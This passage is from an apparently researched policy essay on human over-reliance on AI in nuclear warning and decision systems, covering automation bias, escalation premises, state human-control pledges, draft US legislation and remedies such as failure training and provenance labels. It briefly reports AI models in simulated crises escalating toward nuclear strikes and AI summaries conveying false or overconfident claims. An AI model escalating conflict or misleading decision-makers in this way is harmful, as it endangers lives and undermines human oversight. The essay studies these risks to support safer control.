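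Rank carries even more weight in a nuclear warning conference, where senior advisers mostly listen. An AI assessment that the briefing officer had already endorsed would carry that officer's authority when it reached the president, and anyone who wanted to question the software would have to contradict the officer. Subordinates do not always defer, though. Llewellyn Thompson openly disagreed with Kennedy in October 1962, and Petrov told his superiors that their computer was wrong.

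An AI could also make dissent easier. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the group in about a third of the trials, but when one other person gave the right answer, the pressure to conform fell to about a quarter of its former strength. An AI assessment that differed from the senior officer's view might help a doubtful junior in the same way, because the junior could cite it instead of claiming to know better. If the assessment matched the senior officer's view, the junior would have to dispute both.

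## Does over-reliance on AI raise the risk of nuclear escalation?

A conference of officers can accept a wrong AI assessment and still do no harm, if all they do next is look at the radar again. Over-reliance makes nuclear war more likely only if a wrong assessment leads to a military action and the action leads to something worse. The argument that this could happen has five premises:

1. AI outputs reach people who shape nuclear decisions.
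2. Some of those outputs will be wrong in a crisis.
3. People will sometimes follow the wrong ones when they should not.
4. Ambiguity and short time prevent anyone from correcting the error.
5. An adversary sees the resulting alert or strike, and its reaction seems to confirm the error.

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could trigger a war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation spirals and overwhelming leaders with information.

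If all five premises are true, AI could help cause a nuclear war. It might still make nuclear war less likely overall, because officers without AI also accept false warnings, and AI could prevent some of those mistakes.

### AI outputs reach the people who decide

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) argues that leaders would neither hand nuclear decisions to a machine nor blindly follow its advice, because they trust their own judgement too much to do either. He notes that the US defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop, meaning that a system cannot act until a human approves. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The large number of requests makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because a military is unlikely to publish its most secret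 projects.

Herbert Lin agrees that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer order a launch. But his *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes software that takes in satellite and radar data and gives the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. The leader still decides, as the government promised, but knows only what the software has supplied. AI-generated information can also reach decision-makers without anyone choosing to rely on AI, as the false report about the Chinese ship did.

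Government promises of human control cover some uses of AI in nuclear decisions more clearly than others. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions, which could include assessing a warning. The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lin thinks it is unclear whether such commitments extend to early warning. An AI-generated intelligence summary written weeks before a crisis probably falls outside all of them.

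A government might even have a reason to delegate the launch itself. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, gave British members of parliament and the public a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. The Soviet system Perimeter is a partial precedent. It watched for signs of a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, passed launch authority to a lower-level officer.

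However, Perimeter left the final decision to a person, and the survey measured how targets might react to an automated threat, not whether a leader would dare to make one. Singer is probably right that leaders will keep the decision for themselves. That doesn't undermine the first premise, which is about what leaders know when they decide.

### Some outputs will be wrong in a crisis

Every warning system makes mistakes, so saying that AI will too is a weak criticism. A sceptic could reply that AI only needs to make fewer mistakes than the equipment and people it replaces.

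A low average error rate is less reassuring if the errors come at the worst times. Messmer argues that peacetime data are a poor guide to a crisis. A system could therefore perform well for years and then fail when governments start behaving unusually. An adversary could also try to cause errors. According to Singer, China has practised ways to "break intelligence" in recent war games, in preparation for battles in which each side uses AI to distort what the other side's AI perceives.

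Deception by a nuclear-armed state would be more likely to cause omission errors than false alarms, because the state has much to gain from hiding its missiles and little from convincing its opponent that it is about to attack. A third party might want to fabricate a threat, though, and Sethi's *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* counts this among the ways AI could destabilise deterrence.

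Lin believes that an AI combining all the early-warning data in November 1979 would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack for a real one. That depends on the AI reading the same processed data as the displays, which gave no reason to doubt that the attack was real. An AI connected directly to the sensors would have had the evidence that exposed the error.

### People will follow some of the wrong outputs

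In experiments, some people abandoned sound judgements because an AI advised otherwise, though how often this happened varied widely. A president deciding whether to kill millions of people might check the AI's advice far more carefully than a student does in a flight simulator.

Research on nuclear judgements gives some reason to doubt that high stakes make people think clearly. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. Support for nuclear strikes rose through mechanisms such as psychic numbing, in which people feel less as the number of victims grows. Even people who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as projected American troop deaths increased. These results suggest that bias persists when people think about nuclear war. However, the participants were members of the public considering hypothetical strikes, and the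 experiments measured support for using nuclear weapons, not automation bias or trust in a warning.

Singer's point about self-confidence also counts against his argument. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists overconfidence and the illusion of validity, an unjustified faith in one's own judgements, among the biases that affect leaders, and argues that authoritarian leaders have more freedom to act on them. A confident leader may resist an AI that is wrong, but may also ignore one that is right or welcome a wrong answer that matches an existing belief.

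Leaders cannot correct some earlier mistakes, however carefully they deliberate. If an analyst does not notice that an AI summary has left out something important, the president may deliberate carefully over an incomplete account. SIPRI similarly argues that decision-support systems affect escalation more by undermining the conditions people need to contribute than by removing people.

### Short time and ambiguity prevent correction

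Existing safeguards have a good record. Checks against sensor data exposed the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 within minutes, and showed that the Norwegian rocket was not an attack. AI might speed up such checks and give leaders more time to think.

The time available for a decision still varies greatly between states. Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026) reports SIPRI's estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. India and Pakistan keep their forces less ready, but they are neighbours, so a missile would arrive sooner.

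Singer warns that hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut a decision window of roughly 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. This seems too strong for a country with early-warning satellites, which can detect the rocket that launches a glide weapon. The defender mainly loses early radar confirmation and the ability to predict the target, which makes it harder to check the first warning.

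Faster software would not make the radar check happen sooner. In Blair's sequence, the radars start reporting about a minute after the president's briefing begins. If AI allowed the briefing to start several minutes earlier, the president could use the extra time to question advisers and wait for the radars, or could decide before the radars had reported. The extra time reduces the risk only if people use it for checking. Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) raises the opposite possibility, that commanders will rely on AI recommendations instead of waiting for detailed analysis.

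The safeguards also work best on errors that sensors can expose, and no sensor can show that an adversary dispersed its missiles only out of fear. Leaders usually have longer to judge such a case, perhaps days, but they may still lack decisive evidence. The fourth premise is therefore strongest when no available sensor can expose a false launch warning or correct a mistaken judgement of intent.

### The adversary's reaction seems to confirm the error

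Suppose a false warning leads country A to believe there is a 10% chance that country B is planning an attack. A puts its bombers on alert. B sees this and raises its own alert level, which A's analysts then treat as new evidence about B.

The strength of that evidence depends on whether A's analysts remember what A did first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B would respond to A's alert by raising its own with a probability of 0.9 if it were planning an attack and 0.8 if it were only worried. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, so B's reaction is almost no evidence of a planned attack. An AI with no record of A's alert might instead set the probability that a peaceful B would raise its alert at only 0.1, which would give a likelihood ratio of 9.

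If each side then answers the other's alert again, and the probabilities stay the same, A's estimate changes as follows.

| Stage | Chance that B plans an attack, allowing for A's alerts | Estimate that ignores A's alerts |
|---|---|---|
| After the false warning | 10% | 10% |
| After B's first reaction | 11% | 50% |
| After B's second reaction | 12% | 90% |

The AI mistakes B's response to A for an unprompted act. B may make the same mistake about A, and each government can then treat events that its own alert set off as growing evidence of the other's hostility. This misreading can also create a real danger, because a government convinced that an attack is coming may decide to strike first.

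States do not always react this way. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide to warn Moscow. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Kremlin meetings, recalled in *Inside the Kremlin During the Yom Kippur War* (1995) that Soviet leaders were puzzled and chose not to respond in kind. American officers showed similar restraint when they saw the Soviet alert during Able Archer. None of the false alarms described earlier is known to have set off a spiral of alerts.

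This record makes the fifth premise the least certain of the five, though a handful of cases cannot show that restraint is reliable. Not every path to war depends on the premise, since a leader who launched missiles on a false warning would start a nuclear war without any spiral beforehand.

### Escalation without over-reliance

AI can also increase the risk of nuclear escalation even when everyone trusts it appropriately. SIPRI separates the risks of decision-support systems from those of AI-enabled weapons and sensors that could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. Sethi adds that leaders might overestimate the advantage AI gives them and take greater risks.

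| Scenario | Source | Does it depend on over-reliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials accept an AI's mistaken judgement of an adversary's intentions and see a threat that is not there | SIPRI | Yes |
| A state uses AI in a cyberattack on a space system that serves conventional and nuclear forces, and the target responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack | SIPRI | No |
| AI and better sensors locate missile submarines, which makes a disarming first strike more tempting | Lin | No |
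| An AI with authority to attack satellites in a conventional war hits some that also support nuclear forces | Lin | Only if commanders gave it more authority than its reliability warranted |
| Leaders believe AI has given them a decisive advantage and take greater risks | Sethi | Yes, if they overestimate what it can do |

In the submarine example, the danger grows because the AI works. Better calibration would not help, since both sides would be right to think the submarines had become easier to find. The danger is greatest for states with small forces.

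Experts disagree about how new these dangers are, which was the main question at a SIPRI workshop in Stockholm. Diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, worked through three escalation scenarios there. Lora Saalman, a SIPRI researcher, considers AI an enabler that is unlikely to trigger nuclear use by itself, and thinks regional tensions and misread signals also matter. Singer agrees that people would start the war, but argues that AI makes this more likely through arms racing, miscalculation and faster weapons. He therefore disagrees with Slovic and Lin less than the titles of their essays suggest.

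### How AI could lower the risk

The most direct benefit would be fewer false warnings. Saltini describes software that checks possible launches before anyone alerts political leaders, and that might distinguish between types of attack. If it could tell a single conventional missile from the start of a nuclear attack, it would remove one cause of inadvertent escalation. Lin suggests that AI could also resolve conflicting signals faster. In June 1980, for example, software that compared every display with the sensor readings might have ended the alarm in well under the 33 minutes it took.

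AI could also make unauthorised use of nuclear weapons less likely. The United States continuously evaluates people who work with these weapons for problems such as drug misuse, financial trouble and security violations. Lin proposes that AI sort through this information and flag items for a person to review. AI might also help control physical access by recognising how an authorised person walks. Unauthorised use is a different danger from misjudging an adversary, but any estimate of AI's overall effect on nuclear risk should include it.

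Before a crisis, governments could use AI to explore how one might develop. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, recommends using language models to study escalation pathways while keeping people in launch decisions. Saltini thinks even hallucinations could be useful in war games, because they would present players with situations nobody had planned for. A strange suggestion does little harm in an exercise, where people have time to reject it. But if planners treated the model's scenarios as forecasts, its errors could shape how they read a real crisis.

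There is little public evidence that any of these benefits, or any of the feared harms, has appeared in a working nuclear system, so it would be unfair to count possible failures against AI and ignore possible improvements.

### When fewer false warnings do more harm

Suppose a warning centre receives ten false warnings in a given period and its officers reject 99% of them. On average, they accept one false warning every ten periods. AI then cuts the number of false warnings to four per period, but the officers trust the remaining ones more and reject only 95%. They now accept one every five periods on average, twice as often as before.

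False warnings accepted = number of false warnings × (1 − rejection rate)

To find the break-even point, set 4 × (1 − rejection rate) equal to 0.1. The rejection rate must be 97.5%.

| Situation | False warnings | Rejected | Accepted on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 99% | 0.1 |
| With AI, equally careful officers | 4 | 99% | 0.04 |
| With AI, break-even | 4 | 97.5% | 0.1 |
| With AI, less careful officers | 4 | 95% | 0.2 |

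Rejecting 97.5% of false warnings instead of 99% means accepting one in 40 instead of one in 100. Since AI has made false warnings two and a half times rarer, officers can become up to two and a half times as likely to accept each one before the benefit is lost. If AI cut the number of false warnings to one, officers could reject it only 90% of the time and still break even.

This comparison treats all false warnings as equally convincing, which may overstate the AI's benefit. Suppose that six of the original ten were obvious errors, such as solar glare, and that the officers rejected them all. The 0.1 they accepted came from the other four, of which they rejected 97.5%. If AI removes only the six obvious errors, officers who judge the remaining four exactly as before will still accept 0.1. The AI will have saved them work without preventing any mistakes, and if they become less careful,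 they will accept more false warnings than they did without AI.

The reverse could also happen. Software that matched a rocket's track to a launch notice might remove a convincing false warning and leave the obvious ones, which officers would reject anyway. The number of false warnings an AI removes is therefore a poor measure of safety unless one also knows how convincing they were.

Accepting a warning is also much less serious than launching missiles. Officers might only call a conference or start bomber engines, and several people could still stop the process. There are no public figures for these later steps in an AI-assisted system. As the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out, no current simulation can capture the whole system during a real crisis. The calculation can identify the conditions under which AI would help, but it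 can't establish whether they hold.

### The cost of dismissing a real attack

Officers could reject every false warning by rejecting all warnings, so the comparison also has to include real attacks. Suppose the chance of a real attack in the same period is 1 in 1,000, and officers would dismiss a real warning 20% of the time without AI and 5% with it. AI would then reduce the expected number of dismissed attacks from 0.0002 to 0.00005 but raise the expected number of accepted false warnings from 0.1 to 0.2.

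With these numbers, AI is worth having only if dismissing a real attack is more than about 670 times as bad as accepting a false warning (0.1 ÷ 0.00015). That could easily be true if accepting a warning means starting bomber engines, but is much harder to believe if it means launching nuclear missiles. Launching on a false warning would start a nuclear war. A state that dismissed a real warning could still retaliate with its submarines, and launching immediately would not have stopped the incoming missiles anyway.

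This leaves out deterrence. If an adversary expected officers to dismiss real warnings, it might be more tempted to attack, particularly if its target had no submarines or other forces that could survive a first strike. The chance of an attack would then depend partly on how well the warning system worked.

The figures also assume that the AI passes on every real warning. If it filtered out more than about 16% of them, more real attacks would go unrecognised than before, even though officers dismissed fewer of the warnings they saw.

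### When both sides use AI

A state can control how its own officers use AI, but not how its adversary's officers use it. Suppose states A and B each receive ten false warnings, and without AI their officers accept 1% of them, which is an average of 0.1 per state and 0.2 in total. Both states then adopt an AI system that cuts false warnings from ten to four each. A's officers stay as careful as before and still accept 1%, or 0.04 on average, but B's officers become less careful and accept 5%, or 0.2. The total rises to 0.24, so A faces a greater risk of war by mistake even though it has used AI well.

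Two AI systems could also make the same error, each treating the other side's precautions as preparations for attack. Singer adds that AI capabilities are harder to estimate than ships or missiles, which a rival can count, and that military AI systems may first interact in a live conflict. Neither government would have had a chance to learn how the systems affect each other.

Fear of a rival's AI could make warning even less reliable. Saltini expects some states to respond with technology that disrupts or deceives it. A state might do this defensively, to protect its missiles from a first strike. But if the deception also hid that the missiles were staying in their bases, it would remove evidence that could have reassured the other side.

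Payne's simulated crises, in which models played both leaders, offer a little evidence of how such exchanges might go. Jacobs reports in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that when one model used tactical nuclear weapons, the other stepped back only 18% of the time. But the game's rules encouraged escalation. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the simulation, notes that its random accidents always escalated the crisis and occurred only once it had reached the nuclear threshold. The 18% figure is poor evidence of how real governments would behave, especially if people could overrule the models.

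AI on both sides could also make each safer. If A's software recognised that B was reacting to A's own alert, A could hold back, and B would have less to react to. Both governments would benefit even if only one had the better software. In the break-even calculation, if officers on both sides kept rejecting 99% of false warnings, the total number they accepted would fall from 0.2 to 0.08.

The danger of a wrong assessment depends on what a state can do with it. Lin argues that nobody can judge AI's risks apart from a country's nuclear forces and plans. A country without land-based missiles in silos, for instance, has less reason to launch before an attack arrives. The risk also depends on how many people must agree to a launch. SIPRI lists France, Russia and the United States as states where one leader can order a nuclear strike. It thinks China may require a collective decision, but Singer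 writes that one man holds the authority there. Over-reliance is most dangerous where a single leader can order a launch within minutes, and least dangerous where several people must agree and the warheads are in storage.

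## What human control requires and what reduces over-reliance

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons, while Israel and North Korea have taken no clear public position on AI and nuclear weapons. The seven states' promises can limit over-reliance only if they cover what people read and hear before they decide, and only some do.

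### What states have promised

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Presidents Biden and Xi made the best-known one, which is a single sentence in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The other wordings in the table come from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

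| Who and when | Operative words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| France, Britain and the United States, July 2022 | Human control for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Some of the information, and the order |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US Congress, December 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the order |
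| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | The weapons |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | The decision |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | The information and the order |
| Russia, 2026 (machine translation) | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Unclear |

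The word "informing" is important because it could cover the officer who judges a radar track or the analyst who writes a threat assessment. But the three governments did not define which actions are "critical", and a person can be involved in an action without checking anything, as when an analyst simply forwards a chatbot's answer.

The American officials behind this wording did not mean to keep AI out of warning systems. McGuire, who suggested such a pledge while working at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that reading it as a ban on AI in NC3 is "profoundly wrong". Pranay Vaddi, another former official, called the US–China sentence "much simpler, less expansive" than the American one. He declined to call it an agreement, describing it as the same sentence in both governments' accounts of a meeting. It was still the first time the two countries had made this statement, according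 to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

International meetings have spread the wording without making it more precise. The document from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea repeats the phrase about "informing and executing", and the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it. Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command and control. Pakistan has told the UN that it supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, while Russia opposes putting that phrase into international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions and no active talks among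 the major nuclear powers on how to enforce the principle.

Some states without nuclear weapons dislike the principle of human control itself because their officials worry that endorsing it might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*). The United States left the sentence on human control out of a 2023 declaration on military AI when it wanted more countries to sign.

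The promises also leave out most conventional weapons. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for these, which Su and colleagues describe as a lower standard. That standard would apply to a conventional strike on a radar that is also used to detect nuclear missiles, even though the strike could start a nuclear crisis.

### What Congress might require

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved stricter rules on AI in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*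 describes two more bills. Senator Elissa Slotkin's would stop the Pentagon from using AI to authorise a nuclear launch. Senator Adam Schiff's would require records of how the military selected targets, so that reviewers could examine them after an attack.

The committee's draft would also require that operators have enough data to monitor a system, a way to stop it and a record of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures and near misses. This could be the draft's most useful provision for studying over-reliance, since the public knows about the false report on the Chinese ship only because people spoke anonymously to reporters. The office that would test the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, which makes the testing rules look less dependable.

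None of this was law by late November 2026. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain on 17 November, and Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026) reported that Congress was still negotiating the final text on 28 November.

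A strict ban on AI launch decisions would not have stopped the report about the ship, because an analyst sent it, officers planned the operation, and people would have carried out the boarding. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, uses the case to argue that a human in the loop gives little protection if that person is working from false information. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that bad intelligence officers have always left out how uncertain they were. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

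### Four conditions of effective control

A person controls a decision only if they could realistically have found out that the AI was wrong and acted on it. That takes four things:

1. Evidence they can inspect apart from the AI's output.
2. Time to inspect it.
3. Competence to judge what it means and where the AI is likely to fail.
4. Freedom to disagree without breaking orders or risking punishment.

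If any one of these conditions is missing, the others are not enough. The commanders in the ship case had no separate evidence, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. On 6 June 1980, the duty officer had orders to alert the bombers whether or not he believed the warning.

Su and colleagues summarise a similar list from a 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons. States told the UN that operators need enough information, the ability to exercise judgement, and the power to limit, redirect or switch off the weapon. The summary does not mention time, perhaps because states were thinking about weapons whose limits a person can set in advance. The power to switch a system off is also less useful for decision support, because switching off a program does not change what someone already believes from reading its summary.

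### A president with six minutes

Suppose a president receives an AI-written summary ten minutes after a launch and must decide within six minutes. The summary reports with high confidence that five missiles are heading for the United States. It adds that the adversary dispersed its mobile launchers two days ago, "consistent with preparation for a first strike".

The president has no sensor data but can ask whether the radars have detected the missiles. In Blair's sequence, the radars start reporting at about this time, so an answer could arrive before the deadline. The sentence about a first strike is a judgement of intent, which no sensor can check.

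A 300-word summary takes two minutes to read aloud at a normal speaking pace of 150 words a minute. If presenting the response options takes another two, the president has two minutes left for questions.

Presidents are not trained to recognize when a missile-tracking program fails, but they do not need that training if they have learned to ask which statements came from a sensor, which came from software, and who has checked them. They would have to learn this before a nuclear alert, because few people would think to ask during one.

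The president is completely free to disagree, since nobody can overrule a decision not to launch. A warning officer is in nearly the opposite position, with the data and training but also a checklist to follow. Neither meets all four conditions alone. The officer has to check the warning and tell the president the results, including what nobody had time to check. If nobody has confirmed the attack, the president's best choice may be to wait.

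Under the pledges, this president would count as in control even if the officers had checked nothing. The remedies below are meant to supply the missing conditions. Very few researchers have tested them on soldiers, and apart from the thesis on a simulated crisis, nobody seems to have tested them on a nuclear decision. Most of the evidence therefore comes from medicine, aviation and online experiments.

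### Practising with a system that fails

Training can let officers see a program fail before they have to rely on it, which seemed to help participants in the thesis. In an experiment reported in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people used a diagnostic aid to manage a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the aid's rare failures during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. The people who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least.

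General training in AI may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. In a 2025 preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had completed about 20 hours of AI training. Doctors whose chatbot advice contained some planted errors scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice had none. Part of that gap may be the loss of good advice, because the second group got correct help every time, but the training did not let the first group make up the difference.

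Practice is especially important for omission errors, because people are bad at spotting rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airports deal with this by having software add pictures of weapons to the X-rays of real bags, so screeners regularly have something to find.

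A warning centre cannot safely copy the airports' practice of showing staff false threats on live displays. In November 1979 a simulated attack accidentally appeared on the live displays, and deliberately putting false missiles there would risk the same accident. Officers therefore have to practise on a separate system, where they know the missiles are not real and probably expect the software to fail.

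Too much of this training could cause algorithm aversion. If the program fails in one exercise out of three but only once in 1,000 real cases, officers may learn to distrust a system they should usually follow. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling officers the real failure rate and including exercises where the program is right and the officer's first impression is wrong. They also need to include both false alarms and missed attacks, since an officer who has seen only false alarms may become too quick to dismiss the program's warnings.

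### Recording a judgement first

An officer could look at the sensor data and write down a confidence level before seeing the AI's. That way, the officer has to examine the evidence, and any disagreement with the AI becomes visible. American warning teams already report no, medium or high confidence, so this might add only seconds.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals, and one design made them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an organisation that chose software by asking its users might reject the safer version.

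Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so this reduced their trust without making it better calibrated. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

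The military aircraft experiments already used this remedy, since participants always answered before seeing the AI's advice. They might have over-relied on the AI more often if it had answered first, and they may have rejected some good advice because they were attached to their first answer. No published experiment with soldiers has compared answering before seeing the AI's advice with answering after.

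A commander could soften this effect by treating a disagreement as a reason to look at the data again, instead of asking the officer to defend the first answer. An officer who writes "30% likely" can also revise the figure with less embarrassment than one who wrote "false alarm". But the method fails if the AI has already filtered the data, because the officer's supposedly separate judgement would then depend on the AI's selection.

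### Showing uncertainty and reasons

A program can display its confidence in each case, so that users know when to check. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 flight instructors, who used a computer aid to deal with ice on the aircraft in a simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw its confidence from moment to moment. The second group stalled less often and was more likely to change their response when the first one did not work.

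This depends on the confidence figure being accurate, which engineers can check for missile tracks but not for judgements of intent. Displaying both kinds of figure in the same way would make those for intent seem as well tested as those for missile tracks.

Even good confidence scores may not improve decisions much if the user knows nothing that the AI does not. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust an AI but did not by themselves make the joint decisions of person and AI more accurate. An analyst with a human source, or an officer with a separate sensor, has more to contribute.

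Explanations have a weaker record than confidence scores. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with severe breathing problems. Some saw advice from an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations showed which parts of a chest X-ray the AI had used, so a doctor could in principle have noticed that it had relied on the wrong part of the image.

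| Advice | Change in accuracy, from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard AI, no explanation | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard AI with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased AI, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanation recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased AI, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

Explanations can also increase misplaced trust. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested people who had AI advice on judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. An explanation feels like additional evidence, even if it comes from the same program and data. Language models make this worse because they can write a fluent justification for almost any conclusion. If a model is given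 a photograph of dispersed launchers and writes a paragraph on why they mean an attack is coming, the paragraph adds no information to the photograph, but it will probably persuade more people than the photograph alone would.

It may be better to use the same ability to generate objections to the software's own conclusion. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two tools designed to slow users down. One is a "reflection machine", a program that questions the user's reasoning. The other presents what philosophers call defeaters, claims that would undermine a conclusion if true. For the dispersal, a defeater might be that the adversary lost a radar an hour earlier. The case for these tools so far rests more on philosophical argument than on experiments.

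Alternative explanations can mislead too. An intelligent program could always find an innocent explanation for a real attack, and a reader who sees three possibilities side by side may assume they are equally likely. Alternatives also take time to read. An analyst with two days can compare three explanations, but a president with six minutes probably needs only the most important reason the summary might be wrong.

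### Labelling what the AI produced

A label showing that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have led the commanders in the ship case to ask for a check earlier.

People's reactions to an AI label are harder to predict. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to about 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. But in the trust game described earlier, players followed advice more when it carried an AI label. The same label could therefore cause algorithm aversion in one office and automation bias in another.

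Labels on AI-assisted reports would be more useful if they showed how a particular claim was produced and whether anyone had checked it. A commander who reads "Cargo identified by a chatbot from the manifest; no analyst has checked it" knows to have the claim checked, whereas "produced with AI" could mean that a program corrected the spelling. Once most reports use AI for something, the general label will appear on nearly all of them and people will stop reading it.

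The label also has to remain when the text is edited. The officer who shortened "possible centrifuge parts" to "centrifuge parts" would probably also have cut a sentence about the chatbot. Software could attach the provenance record to each claim and copy it into every summary, but people would still repeat the claim aloud without it.

Another approach is to have the system check its sources before it recommends anything. Palantir changed its Maven system to do this after the strike on the school in Minab, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Keating. The check could catch a record that is years out of date, but it is not independent confirmation, because a program that misread a document once may misread it again.

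### A warning channel without AI

A warning centre that adopts AI could still send at least one sensor's readings to a separate screen, through older software that engineers understand well. Staff could then compare the AI's output with those readings, preserving the kind of check that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

Someone also has to decide what to do when the two channels disagree. Suppose each detects 99% of attacks and their errors are independent. If officers act only when both channels report an attack, they will miss about 2% of attacks, compared with 1% for a single channel. If they act when either one does, they will miss almost none but face nearly twice as many false alarms. Starting bomber engines on either warning does little harm, but any irreversible action should require both.

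Keeping AI out of one channel does not guarantee that the channels' errors are independent. It also costs money, and a ministry that has just bought a better system may see the old one as waste. Officers who insist that the channels agree will dismiss a correct warning if the AI detects a new kind of missile that the older software cannot recognise.

The people who use the channel have to keep their skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28% of the time before the clinics adopted the AI and 22% of the time afterwards. The study was not a randomised experiment, so some other change at the clinics may have caused the drop. If the AI was responsible, the drop came after only a few months of use, and a warning officer might go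 years without having to read a sensor unaided.

Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear systems could have a shutdown mechanism, like the one major technology companies promised in 2024 for AI models whose risks become intolerable. Officers could use it during a crisis only if they had another way to watch for missiles and still had the skills to do that monitoring.

### Appointed dissent

Someone whose job is to challenge an assessment can do so without having to find the courage to interrupt a superior. Before a group accepts an AI's conclusion, this person could ask what the sensors would show if the conclusion were false.

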